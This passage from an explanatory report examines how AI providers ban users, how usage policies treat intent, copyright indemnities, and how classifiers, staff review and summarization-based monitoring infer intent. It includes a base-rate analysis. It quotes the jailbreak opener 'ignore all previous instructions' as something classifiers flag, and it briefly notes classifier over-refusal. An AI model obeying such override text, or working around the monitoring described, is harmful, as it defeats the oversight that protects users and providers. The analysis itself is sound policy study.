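Anthropic's best defence is that it sometimes has to act before it can be sure, since waiting for proof could allow serious harm. This justifies quick action better than permanent action. Courts also assess a term by what it permitted when the parties made the contract, so Anthropic would have to defend the harshest use the clause allows, even if it normally sends warnings. The clause therefore looks vulnerable as a basis for termination, and more so if Anthropic also keeps the fee.

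If the court found the clause unfair, the clause would not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract would still apply. The judge could not fix the clause by adding the word "reasonably". The Court of Justice ruled out such changes in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), because companies would have little reason to avoid unfair terms if courts simply rewrote them. Without the clause, Anthropic would need another ground for the ban.

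The consumer might then claim compensation. Anthropic's European terms contain a similar cap, of six months' fees or €100, but it does not apply to liability that the law forbids Anthropic to limit. The annex also lists terms that inappropriately restrict consumers' rights when a supplier fails to perform, so consumers might be able to challenge the cap itself.

### Why providers ban users instead of suing them

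Providers would face more legal obstacles if they sued users. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that model makers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sought damages or an injunction, although users break the terms regularly. Henderson and Lemley think the companies have good reason not to sue.

A company that owns the copyright in its software can sue for infringement when a customer goes beyond the licence. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies mostly lack this option. Copyright probably does not protect a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers it learns in training), so these companies have little to license.

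A provider could sue for breach of contract instead, but copyright preemption might block the claim. Under this doctrine, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would create rights similar to copyright where Congress did not grant them. American courts disagree about how far the doctrine applies to contracts. Henderson and Lemley expect rules on responsible use to survive somewhat better than rules against building competing models. They think the federal laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection offer providers limited help.

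An account suspension avoids these problems because the provider can carry it out without a court. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies sell much beyond access to the computing power that produces the answers, and a provider can withdraw that access by itself. A user who objects must then sue, and the caps and forum clauses favor the provider. Suspension depends on control of the service, so a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot switch off the copies.

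Doubts about whether the terms are enforceable do not necessarily help a banned user. If a court held that the terms never formed a contract, the user could not rely on the implied covenant or on a promise of notice, and the provider might have no duty to serve the user.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, partly because private restrictions can discourage good-faith research. They acknowledge that this would leave model makers with even fewer tools against misuse. If they are right about the courts, providers will continue to rely heavily on suspensions, and therefore on their own findings about users.

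### Decisions on AI accounts so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a user's challenge to a ban by an AI provider. This is probably largely because the sums at stake are small, though some disputes may also be out of public view in private arbitration. A provider can also resolve a complaint by restoring the account, as Anthropic did for Belo.

The closest regulatory action concerns online shopping. In April 2026, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission corrected 11 categories of unfair terms at seven platforms, including Coupang and Naver, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission issued corrections to unfair contract terms in e-commerce platforms* (2026). The problems included "arbitrary operating rights". The case suggests that a regulator can challenge a discretion clause without waiting for a customer to sue, but it sets no rule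 for chatbots.

A US court has ordered an AI provider to keep a user's account suspended. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that a woman had sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot fuelled his delusions. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, the day before she sued. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the company to maintain the suspension until a hearing on 6 May.

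The woman also alleged in her complaint that OpenAI's automated system had earlier, in August 2025, flagged the same account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. She alleged that a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day and concluded that the suspension was a mistake, even though the chat logs named people the user was targeting. If this is accurate, human review made the outcome worse.

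The April order did not test OpenAI's discretion, because the company had already chosen to suspend the account. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that the user was not a party to the case and so could not assert his own free speech rights.

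## What the terms mean by a user's intent

Anthropic defines "minor" and "qualified person" in its usage policy but not "intent" or "intentionally". In everyday speech, saying that a user meant harm may mean that the user wanted it, expected it or didn't care whether it happened, and a provider can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Many of the rules don't mention the user's state of mind.

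### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and motive

Criminal lawyers separate these ideas because punishments depend on them. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states drew on when rewriting their criminal laws, ranks offenders by whether they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. These distinctions also apply well to contracts such as usage terms, though the code does not govern them.

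Suppose a client asks a freelance programmer for an app that reports a phone's location and shows no icon. The programmer writes it with an AI model's help, and the client secretly installs it on his ex-wife's phone and uses it to follow her. The programmer's part could fit any of the following descriptions.

| Term | Meaning | The programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intent in the strict sense | Trying to bring the result about | Wants the ex-wife to be followed |
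| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result, wanted or not | Wants only the fee, but the client has explained whose phone it is for |
| Recklessness | Seeing a serious risk and taking it without good reason | Suspects something because of the missing icon, and delivers the app anyway |
| Constructive knowledge | Being unaware of something that a reasonable person would have known | Never wonders about the missing icon, though most programmers would |
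| Motive | The reason behind the act | Needs money, or believes that the ex-wife has abducted a child |

The ex-wife suffers the same harm in every case. Constructive knowledge differs from the others because it isn't a state of mind. It means that the user should have known, so the provider has to work out what a sensible person would have thought, not what the user was thinking. That makes it much easier to establish than purpose, and easier to apply to someone who was merely careless.

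A programmer who cuts the client off with "don't tell me whose phone it is" has a state of mind between knowledge and recklessness, which American courts call wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

Motive and purpose are different, though people often confuse them. A programmer who believes that an ex-wife has abducted a child has a sympathetic motive, but still wants her followed without her consent. Anthropic's rule against tracking people makes no exception for that motive. Anthropic treated deception similarly in October 2026, when it combined its separate rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the section covers both political and commercial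 deception, so it applies to a fake news site whether the person behind it wants votes or money.

### Four kinds of rule

Most of the prohibitions in Anthropic's current policy fall into four groups, depending on which fact decides whether a user broke them.

| Deciding fact | Examples | What the provider has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "Intentionally" bypassing guardrails; "intentionally" concealing who sponsors a message; building a deceptive product "with the intent of causing emotional harm" | What the user was trying to do |
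| Authorisation | Probing a network for weaknesses; tracking a person; training another model on Claude's outputs | Whether the owner, the person or Anthropic agreed |
| Content | Sexualising minors, even in fiction; depicting sex acts | What the text or image contains |
| Status | Using Claude from an unsupported region; returning after a ban | Who the user is, or where |

When Anthropic refers to a user's state of mind in these prohibitions, it refers to purpose and never uses "knowingly" or "recklessly". Read strictly, the intent rules therefore don't cover a programmer who is certain that a woman will be stalked but only wants the fee. The rule on compiling dossiers uses the words "in order to", and harassing her isn't the programmer's purpose.

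Anthropic closes much of this gap by looking at the tool instead of its maker. It forbids people to create tools "designed to" monitor devices without the owner's authorisation. A reviewer can often infer a tool's purpose from its features. If an app hides itself from the phone's owner, that is strong evidence that it was designed for unauthorised monitoring, whatever its author had in mind. This works less well for ordinary tracking software, which a parent and a stalker might both install.

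Authorisation rules depend on whether someone other than the user has given permission, so a user who is mistaken about that can break the rule in good faith. Content rules apply whatever the user's purpose. Anthropic bans material that sexualises minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay", so even a serious novelist who requests it breaks the rule. If fiction were exempt, anyone could avoid the rule by saying the request was for a story. Anthropic still has to interpret the content, since people will disagree about when a scene between two 17-year-olds sexualises them.

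Status rules are the simplest, and the harshest on people who break them unknowingly. A tourist who opens Claude in an unsupported country is in breach even if they don't know it is unsupported, because the rule depends only on where they are. Age limits are also status rules, though Anthropic leaves them to its terms of service.

Some rules depend on another fact as well as intent. A user breaks the rule against bypassing guardrails only by doing so intentionally and without Anthropic's authorisation, so a researcher whom Anthropic has asked to attack the model does not break it, even though they act intentionally. The conditions for high-risk uses depend on procedure. An employer who lets Claude reject job applicants without review by a qualified person breaks these conditions, even if it meant to treat the applicants fairly.

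### Rules that name no state of mind

Anthropic forbids users to create or spread "deceptive or misleading information" about people, events or laws. A student who asks Claude to polish an essay containing an honest mistake about the French Revolution has created misleading information about an event. Anthropic very likely doesn't want to punish the student, but to avoid doing so it has to read into the rule a requirement that the policy doesn't contain, such as that the user knew the information was false or wanted to mislead.

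The word "facilitate", which appears in around 20 of the prohibitions, causes the same problem because people can facilitate something deliberately or by accident. If a developer uses Claude to build a hotel-booking system and a trafficker later books a room through it, the developer has facilitated human trafficking in a purely causal sense.

Each list of prohibitions opens with "using our products or services to". The word "to" can express a purpose, as in "she used the money to bribe him", or merely a result. If it expresses a purpose throughout, every prohibition requires intent, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on sexualising minors that expressly covers fiction. If it only describes a result, the student is in breach. Neither reading works for the whole policy, so Anthropic must choose between them for each rule.

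Criminal statutes can have similar gaps. Under the Model Penal Code, an offence that names no mental state requires at least recklessness. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had posted violent lyrics about his wife and others on Facebook. The statute on threats didn't specify a mental state, and the trial judge had let the jury convict him if a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as threats. The Court held that this was not enough for a conviction.

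Contract law has the opposite default, so someone who breaks a promise is generally in breach even if they did so innocently. A usage policy is a contract, but its prohibitions and sanctions resemble those of criminal law, so a lawyer could argue for either default. Since November 2026, Anthropic has also needed only a suspicion to act, so a reviewer can close an account without deciding which mental state, if any, the rule requires.

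The problem grows when the model acts by itself. Anthropic holds users responsible for ensuring that their agents, models that carry out tasks through browsers and other software, comply with its policy, and OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions its agentic features take on their behalf. A salesperson might tell an agent to find customers, and the agent might start collecting private phone numbers, which the salesperson never intended. OpenAI requires users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task", including clear instructions and limits. A user can fail to meet this requirement through carelessness alone, so it is closer to constructive knowledge than to intent.

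### A tester, a novelist and an employer

A penetration tester attacks a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Suppose a tester has agreed a job by phone and the signed letter is still in the client's office. Anthropic allows security work "with the authorization of the system owner" and doesn't require the authorisation to be in writing, so this tester has broken no rule, though they would struggle to prove they had permission. Anthropic also requires commercial customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. A tester who refused to produce the letter once it arrived could breach that term, even though the testing was legitimate.

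Suppose the client rents its server from a hosting company that never agreed to the test. If the hosting company counts as the system's owner, the tester got permission from the wrong party. The tester had a legitimate purpose and didn't know about the problem, though they probably should have, because a careful tester checks who controls a machine before attacking it. The wording of the rule doesn't distinguish this tester from someone who breaks in to steal. A fair provider would treat the two very differently, but would have to rely on its own sense of proportion to do so.

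Under authorisation rules, a provider doesn't have to judge what a tester wants, but it does have to judge whether the tester has permission, usually without being able to see the document that grants it. Security schemes that check testers in advance solve part of this problem. The stakes have also risen as models have become better at working alone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) gave that improvement as the background to its cybersecurity changes, which took effect in September 2025.

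A novelist might ask which poison a country doctor in the 1930s would have mistaken for heart failure, and how quickly it would kill. A real poisoner could send the same message. The most relevant term prohibits facilitating "any act of violence". The novelist wants the answer for a plot, and has no reason to expect that anyone will be poisoned. She knows that a reader could copy the method, but if the facts are in any toxicology handbook, she is hardly reckless, because her book adds little to the risk and she has a good reason to write it.

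If she asks how to make a nerve agent, with quantities, her purpose may be just as innocent. But the instructions would work equally well outside the novel, and a scene can do without them. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to "design, synthesize, produce" chemical weapons, and the weapons section has no exception for fiction, although the ban on impersonation has one. It makes sense for Claude to refuse the recipe whoever is asking, and it doesn't need to judge her intent to do so. But if Anthropic closed her account because it concluded that she wanted to poison someone, it would be wrong, even though the refusal was right.

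In the third case, an employee of a marketing firm uses the firm's account to write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. The employee acted with purpose, but the firm didn't know. Anthropic makes commercial customers responsible for "all activity" under their accounts, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a nearly identical clause, so the firm is responsible even though it neither knew of nor intended the phishing. The law often treats employers this way because they choose their staff and can supervise them. If Anthropic suspends the firm's account, it agrees to make reasonable efforts to restore access once the cause "is cured, where curable", and removing the employee from the account would presumably count as a cure.

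The firm's state of mind matters more when money is at stake. The OpenAI agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for "gross negligence or willful misconduct". If the employee's deliberate act counts as the firm's own misconduct, OpenAI could claim more than the cap. The agreement does not specify whose state of mind counts, so an arbitrator would have to decide. The firm must also cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI over the phishing, without a cap and regardless of what the firm knew.

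OpenAI notes that administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read employees' content and see logs of their use. If no administrator opened the logs, having access to them does not mean the firm knew about the phishing, but it does make it easier to argue that the firm should have known.

### An hour of abuse

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The company meant the rule for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Its announcement lists exceptions for common forms of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing or research on models, but the usage policy contains only the one-line prohibition. A user who relied on an exception would therefore be citing evidence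 of what Anthropic meant by "needless", rather than a term of the contract.

Whether an hour of abusing Claude breaks the rule depends on why the user did it. A programmer may have been swearing at Claude because it kept breaking the same code. A screenwriter may have been trying out dialogue for a sadistic character, with Claude as the victim. A researcher may have been measuring whether abuse makes the model less careful. Someone else may just have been bored. The four transcripts could look much alike, particularly if the screenwriter and the researcher never explained what they were doing. Kimmins (2026) pointed out in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that it isn't clear how Anthropic will distinguish frustration from gratuitous cruelty.

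Under this rule, a good enough purpose makes acceptable what would otherwise be a violation. This reverses the usual role of intent, in which a bad purpose turns an acceptable act into a violation. The purpose must also be something beyond the cruelty itself, because otherwise the bored user's enjoyment of it would count.

The policy's word "needless" depends on whether the user has a reason for the behaviour, while the announcement's word "discernible" depends on whether an observer can see that reason. A woman rehearsing what she would like to shout at an abusive father has a reason, but Anthropic could not discern it unless she mentioned it. Her behaviour is therefore acceptable under the policy's wording but may not be under the announcement's.

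Even simple rudeness can have a purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* describes a 2025 preprint in which Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar asked ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in different tones. The model averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the politest. An earlier paper by Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite wording often made answers worse. A user who had read only the first study might insult Claude to get better work out of it, and the insults would have a purpose even if the user was wrong about their effect.

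Cruelty ordinarily means wanting a victim to suffer, or being indifferent to their suffering. Many users are sure that Claude feels nothing, so they can't intend to hurt it and don't know that they are causing suffering. Recklessness comes closest, but it requires the person to see a serious risk, and people disagree about whether there is one. Anthropic describes itself as "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the probability that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, rejects the premise. The rule is easier to apply if "cruel" describes the behaviour and not the attitude behind it. Anthropic then has to establish whether a user kept up conduct that would be cruel toward a person, but not what the user believed about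 machines.

On Claude.ai and Claude Code, Anthropic's main response will still be to let Claude end the conversation, EconoTimes reports. This is a mild measure, since the user can open a new chat straight away. Anthropic first gave the ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, for rare and extreme conversations in which attempts to redirect the user had failed. Goa adds that Claude will not end a conversation if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others, and that Anthropic has published no figures on how often the feature is used.

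Ending a chat is therefore much more like a refusal than a punishment. The model decides from the current conversation, and if it misjudges the screenwriter, she loses a few minutes. A weak inference about her purpose is enough to justify ending a chat, but it would not be enough to justify closing her account.

Anthropic's contract also allows termination, in principle, on suspicion of needless cruelty, because its general sentence on enforcement covers every rule in the policy. The line on cruelty doesn't itself mention bans, as Sood (2026) observed of the new wording in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. The position of customers who reach Claude through the API is less certain. The rule applies to them, but Anthropic's statement about its primary response mentions only Claude.ai and Claude Code.

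### Losing copyright cover

Intent also matters when a third party sues a customer over a model's output. A model can reproduce a protected work without the user recognising it, and under American law an innocent copier still infringes copyright. If the infringement is wilful, the maximum statutory damages rise from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. To reassure business customers, the large providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's legal costs. They attach conditions to it because they don't want to pay for customers who set out to copy.

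Microsoft and Google both described the limits of their indemnities in terms of intent when they announced them. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot Copyright Commitment in September 2023, it required customers to use the built-in content filters and not to attempt to generate infringing material. Google announced a month later that its indemnity for generated output would not cover customers who intentionally created or used output to infringe others' rights. A company's formal contract terms can be stricter than its announcement.

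OpenAI and Anthropic set a lower threshold for losing indemnity. OpenAI's indemnity for API and Enterprise customers does not apply if the customer or its end users "knew or should have known" that the output was infringing or likely to infringe. Anthropic excludes claims arising from use that the customer "knows or reasonably should know" violates someone's rights. Both are constructive knowledge standards, so a customer can lose its indemnity without intending or noticing a violation.

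Suppose an advertising agency asks a model for a cartoon mouse and publishes the result. If the agency asked for Mickey Mouse by name, it would fail all four companies' tests. If it made a general request and didn't notice that it had received Mickey Mouse, it would not have intended to copy the character, but it should have known, so OpenAI and Anthropic could decline to pay. If the mouse copied a drawing by an obscure illustrator, neither company's exclusion would apply, because no reasonable agency would have recognised it.

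The two clauses differ in three ways that could decide a claim. OpenAI counts the knowledge of end users, so a software company could lose cover because one of its own customers recognised a copied image. Anthropic mentions only its customer's knowledge, although a tribunal may well attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. OpenAI also withdraws cover if infringement was merely "likely", a word missing from Anthropic's clause. Anthropic withdraws cover only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the excluded conduct, which leaves room for partial cover, while OpenAI's indemnity simply "does not apply".

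A constructive knowledge standard is easier to defend here than it would be for a ban. A customer with unconditional cover would have little reason to check what it publishes, and a provider could rarely prove that somebody had noticed a resemblance and kept quiet. But it is hard to define a reasonable level of checking for a business that generates thousands of images a day, and neither company does so.

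Several exclusions apply whatever the customer knew, so even an honest business can lose its protection. Both companies exclude trademark claims based on commercial use of the output. OpenAI withdraws cover if the customer or its end users switched off, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature, or had no right to use the material they put in. It also offers no cover for beta services. Anthropic excludes claims arising from the customer's changes to the output.

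Anthropic's broadest exclusion could cancel its promise to indemnify customers if an arbitrator read it literally. Neither side has to indemnify the other to the extent that a claim arises from the other's "violations of law, or breach of the Agreement". Copyright infringement is a violation of law, and the usage policy, which is part of the agreement, prohibits it without naming any mental state. On that reading, a customer would lose its indemnity whenever it had to pay for an infringing output. An arbitrator would very probably reject this reading, because it would leave the indemnity covering almost nothing and make the clause on what the customer "reasonably should know" pointless. But the customer could not rely on the usual rule that ambiguities go against whoever wrote the contract, because Anthropic's terms treat neither side as the drafter.

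### Who decides what the customer knew

Under its commercial terms, Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that someone broke the rules to suspend an account. Both companies' indemnity clauses lack this wording, and coverage depends on what the customer actually knew or should have known, so the provider's opinion has no special weight.

The provider still makes the first decision, because it can refuse to take on the case. The customer must pay its own lawyers while it disputes the refusal. Under Anthropic's terms, the two sides must try to settle for up to 45 days before either can go to arbitration. The arbitration takes place in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires arbitration after an attempt to settle. The arbitrator decides afresh what the customer should have known,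 and the side that relies on an exclusion usually has to prove that it applies.

A provider that takes on a customer's defence has a conflict of interest. It chooses the lawyers and runs the defence, and those lawyers may find an email in which the customer's designer says the picture looks familiar. The email would weaken the customer's position in the copyright case and could also free the provider from paying. Insurers and their policyholders have fought over the same conflict for decades. Anthropic lets customers reject a settlement that would require them to admit wrongdoing, if the refusal is reasonable. OpenAI lets customers take part in their defence at their own expense.

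Challenging a refusal to cover a claim under the copyright indemnity is also more likely to be worth the cost than challenging a ban. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension and generally caps its liability at twelve months' fees. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies its cap to the indemnity. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI also cannot materially reduce the indemnity without the customer's written consent, whereas a provider can usually change its usage policy on its own.

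The two judgments can differ for the same customer. Anthropic's indemnity survives the end of the contract, so a company that lost access because of a reasonable but mistaken suspicion could still require Anthropic to defend it against claims over output it had generated within the rules.

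## How providers infer intent and how sure they must be

Providers usually start with software when they try to infer a user's intent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems first flag a conversation or account. Trained staff then assess it in context, and cases that could involve serious harm go to a deeper investigation. Anthropic's process is broadly similar. At each stage, the company spends more time on fewer people and considers more than the words of a single message.

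### From a flagged message to an investigation

Classifiers do most of the initial screening. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm.

A classifier can detect that a message resembles a request for malware, for example, but the resemblance may have an innocent cause. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier of that name, lists typical mistakes. The classifier flagged fragments such as "Like a gun?" and "Her email inbox", which mean little without the rest of the conversation. It also flagged messages that opened with "ignore all previous instructions", a common start to a jailbreak, even when the request that followed was harmless. In other cases, the researchers thought the classifier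 was right and the test's label was wrong.

Under *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic may temporarily apply stricter filters to users who repeatedly break the rules, and lift them after a period with few or no violations. This is milder than a ban, but stricter filters also produce more false positives, so someone whose legitimate work keeps triggering them may struggle to get them lifted.

Providers can recognise known images of child sexual abuse by hash matching, which compares a short code (a hash) calculated from each uploaded image with those in a database. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) attributes 12,614 of the company's 15,079 child-safety reports from January to June 2026 to this method, and 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new material. A match is strong evidence of what a file contains. The rule bans the content whatever the user's purpose, so Anthropic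 doesn't have to infer intent.

Other purposes become visible only over time. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm that cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

The method Anthropic described in February 2025 works in two stages. A model first writes a short summary of each exchange, including the user's apparent intent. A model then combines the summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to representative exchanges. If a member of staff agrees that the report points to a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model may have cited only exchanges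 that fit its conclusion.

When staff compared the summaries with the original exchanges, they rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. These figures measure whether the summaries were faithful to the text. A summary could faithfully record a click-farm operator's claim to be testing a website and still be wrong about the operator's purpose.

Providers also examine how an account was set up and how its user connects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a bird flu researcher who connected from an unsupported region through American servers, using a privacy-focused email service and an auto-generated username. The user of another account drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, and logged in through proxy servers that a group of banned accounts had also used.

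A payment card can also link accounts. Such signals are good evidence that someone is hiding or has a connection to a banned user, but people also hide for reasons other than malice, such as living in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Several people may also use one account. The account with the grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history could not show what any one customer intended.

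OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

Reviewers cannot give every account that much attention. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, roughly eight times its rate in the previous six months. Many of those bans were probably based on signals such as location or mass sign-ups, which Anthropic can act on without inferring what the user wanted.

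Full investigations can produce much better evidence of purpose, because investigators can compare what a user wrote in different places. One Russia-based user asked Claude for supplier searches, price requests and tender documents, which each looked mundane. The user also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. OpenAI has found similar evidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations.

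Careful users leave less evidence of their intent. Anthropic points out that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people, while more capable ones keep their requests plausible. Some users may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme thought they were doing basic or defensive science, but the programme's aim was biological weapons.

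Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". It banned the scientists in its five biology cases but does not claim that any of them meant harm. In two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, Anthropic said it banned the users for evading its regional restrictions. Those restrictions depend on who or where the user is, so Anthropic could enforce them without deciding what the research was for.

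A finding about one account can also affect others. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group developing software for attack drones, although eight had done only ordinary freelance work. The company says it banned every account it could link to the people involved in this set of weapons cases, so it presumably banned those eight too.

Investigators sometimes care more about danger than about intent. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They added up scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, rather than multiplying them, so a zero on one did not reduce the total to zero. Their example is a beginner who accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no harmful intent, but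 Anthropic would still want to know about the case to improve its safeguards. Additive scoring is a sensible way to choose which cases to examine, but it would be a poor way to decide whom to ban, because the beginner could outscore a would-be criminal who achieved nothing.

### How well people and models judge purpose

Some requests contain no clue to their purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive AI guardrails, paired the same questions with harmless and harmful motives. One question was how to make fire without matches, and in the harmless version a camper wanted to learn survival skills. If a camper and an arsonist send the same question, a reader can judge intent only by how common arsonists are among the people who ask it.

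Other requests contain clues that are easy to misread. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people read difficult prompts, describe in one sentence what the user wanted, and label each prompt safe or harmful. The researchers chose prompts that their own classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, and the final set contained 1,275.

When two people labelled the same prompt, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 means people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree). The new labels matched the original dataset's for only 72% of the prompts. The study can't show which labels were correct, but when two people disagree about whether a prompt is harmful, at least one of them must be wrong.

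Models had more trouble than people in describing a user's intent. Ferrao and colleagues measured how close in meaning two descriptions of the same user's intent were. Pairs written by people scored 0.62 on average, while descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.50 against the human ones. Today's best models are far more capable. The researchers also found that classifiers trained to state the user's intent before choosing a label did better on average across five other safety tests.

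These cases were deliberately hard, so disagreement would be much lower in ordinary traffic. But human reviewers at AI companies see a disproportionate number of hard cases, because a classifier has already removed most of the plainly harmless ones.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their help to the user's purpose. Its 115 sets of prompts each covered a single task, with a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that left the purpose open, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered them, and four people checked the result.

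The researchers scored 20 models' answers for helpfulness from 0 to 1, giving any unsafe answer a 0. On the dual-use prompts, the models averaged 0.48, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63. The models lost points mainly by giving dangerous help. When a model safely answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a prompt, its score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. Small changes in wording could also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

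Models were safer when they turned the request into a less risky task and gave concrete help with that. This way, they can help without first deciding what the user intends. General answers were not reliably safe, because a general explanation can still reveal a weakness someone could exploit.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so small differences between models mean little. The four human checkers agreed with the intended label for all of the benign and malicious prompts and 98% of the dual-use ones. People can evidently recognise a purpose when the wording reveals it, but a dishonest user can send the benign version of a prompt.

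Detectors also wrongly flag some plainly harmless requests. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of prompts across seven harmless test sets, depending on the underlying language model. It flagged none of the prompts in the coding and arithmetic sets, but 3% to 6% of those in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version of the company's classifiers refused far too many requests, while an updated version increased refusal rates by only 0.38%.

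### Why most flagged users can be innocent

Even with error rates this low, a flag may not be strong evidence of guilt. The rates measure the share of innocent users whom a detector flags. A reviewer needs to know the share of flagged users who are innocent, which can be very different.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people misusing the service. Its detector catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 950 misusers (95% of 1,000) and 4,995 innocent users (0.5% of 999,000), so only about 16% of the 5,945 flagged accounts belong to misusers. Most flagged users are innocent, despite the low error rate, because innocent users outnumber misusers 999 to 1.

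The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who are really misusing the service. The same detector would produce these results at different base rates:

| Malicious accounts per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Guilty share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans does not measure the base rate of misuse, because it includes mistaken bans and leaves out misusers the company missed.

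The false positive rate matters almost as much. If the detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of innocent accounts, the share of flagged accounts that are guilty in the main example would fall from 16% to 7%. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports an average false positive rate close to 1.2%, but that is for single prompts, and people send many. If each harmless message had an independent 1.2% chance of being flagged, about 70% of innocent users would have at least one flag after 100 messages.

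A provider therefore has good reason to wait for repeated flags before acting against an account. But repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because flags on one account are rarely independent. For example, a security consultant may set off the same classifier every working day for the same innocent reason.

### How much suspicion justifies a ban

Anthropic's policy now requires only a suspicion, and a 16% chance of guilt may well count as one. Whether that should be enough for a ban depends on how bad it is to ban an innocent user compared with failing to ban a guilty one.

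Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is guilty, *W* the cost of wrongly acting against an innocent user, and *L* the cost of leaving a misuser alone. If the provider acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*, because the user is innocent with probability 1 − *p*. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *pL*. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pL*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *L*), so the provider should act when

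*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If missing a misuser is nine times as bad as banning an innocent user, *W* is 1, *L* is 9 and the threshold is 10%. Misusers own 16% of the flagged accounts, which is above the threshold, so the provider should ban them all even though the other 84% belong to innocent users. Banning them all results in 4,995 wrongful bans, while banning none misses 950 misusers, which is as bad as 8,550 wrongful bans (950 × 9).

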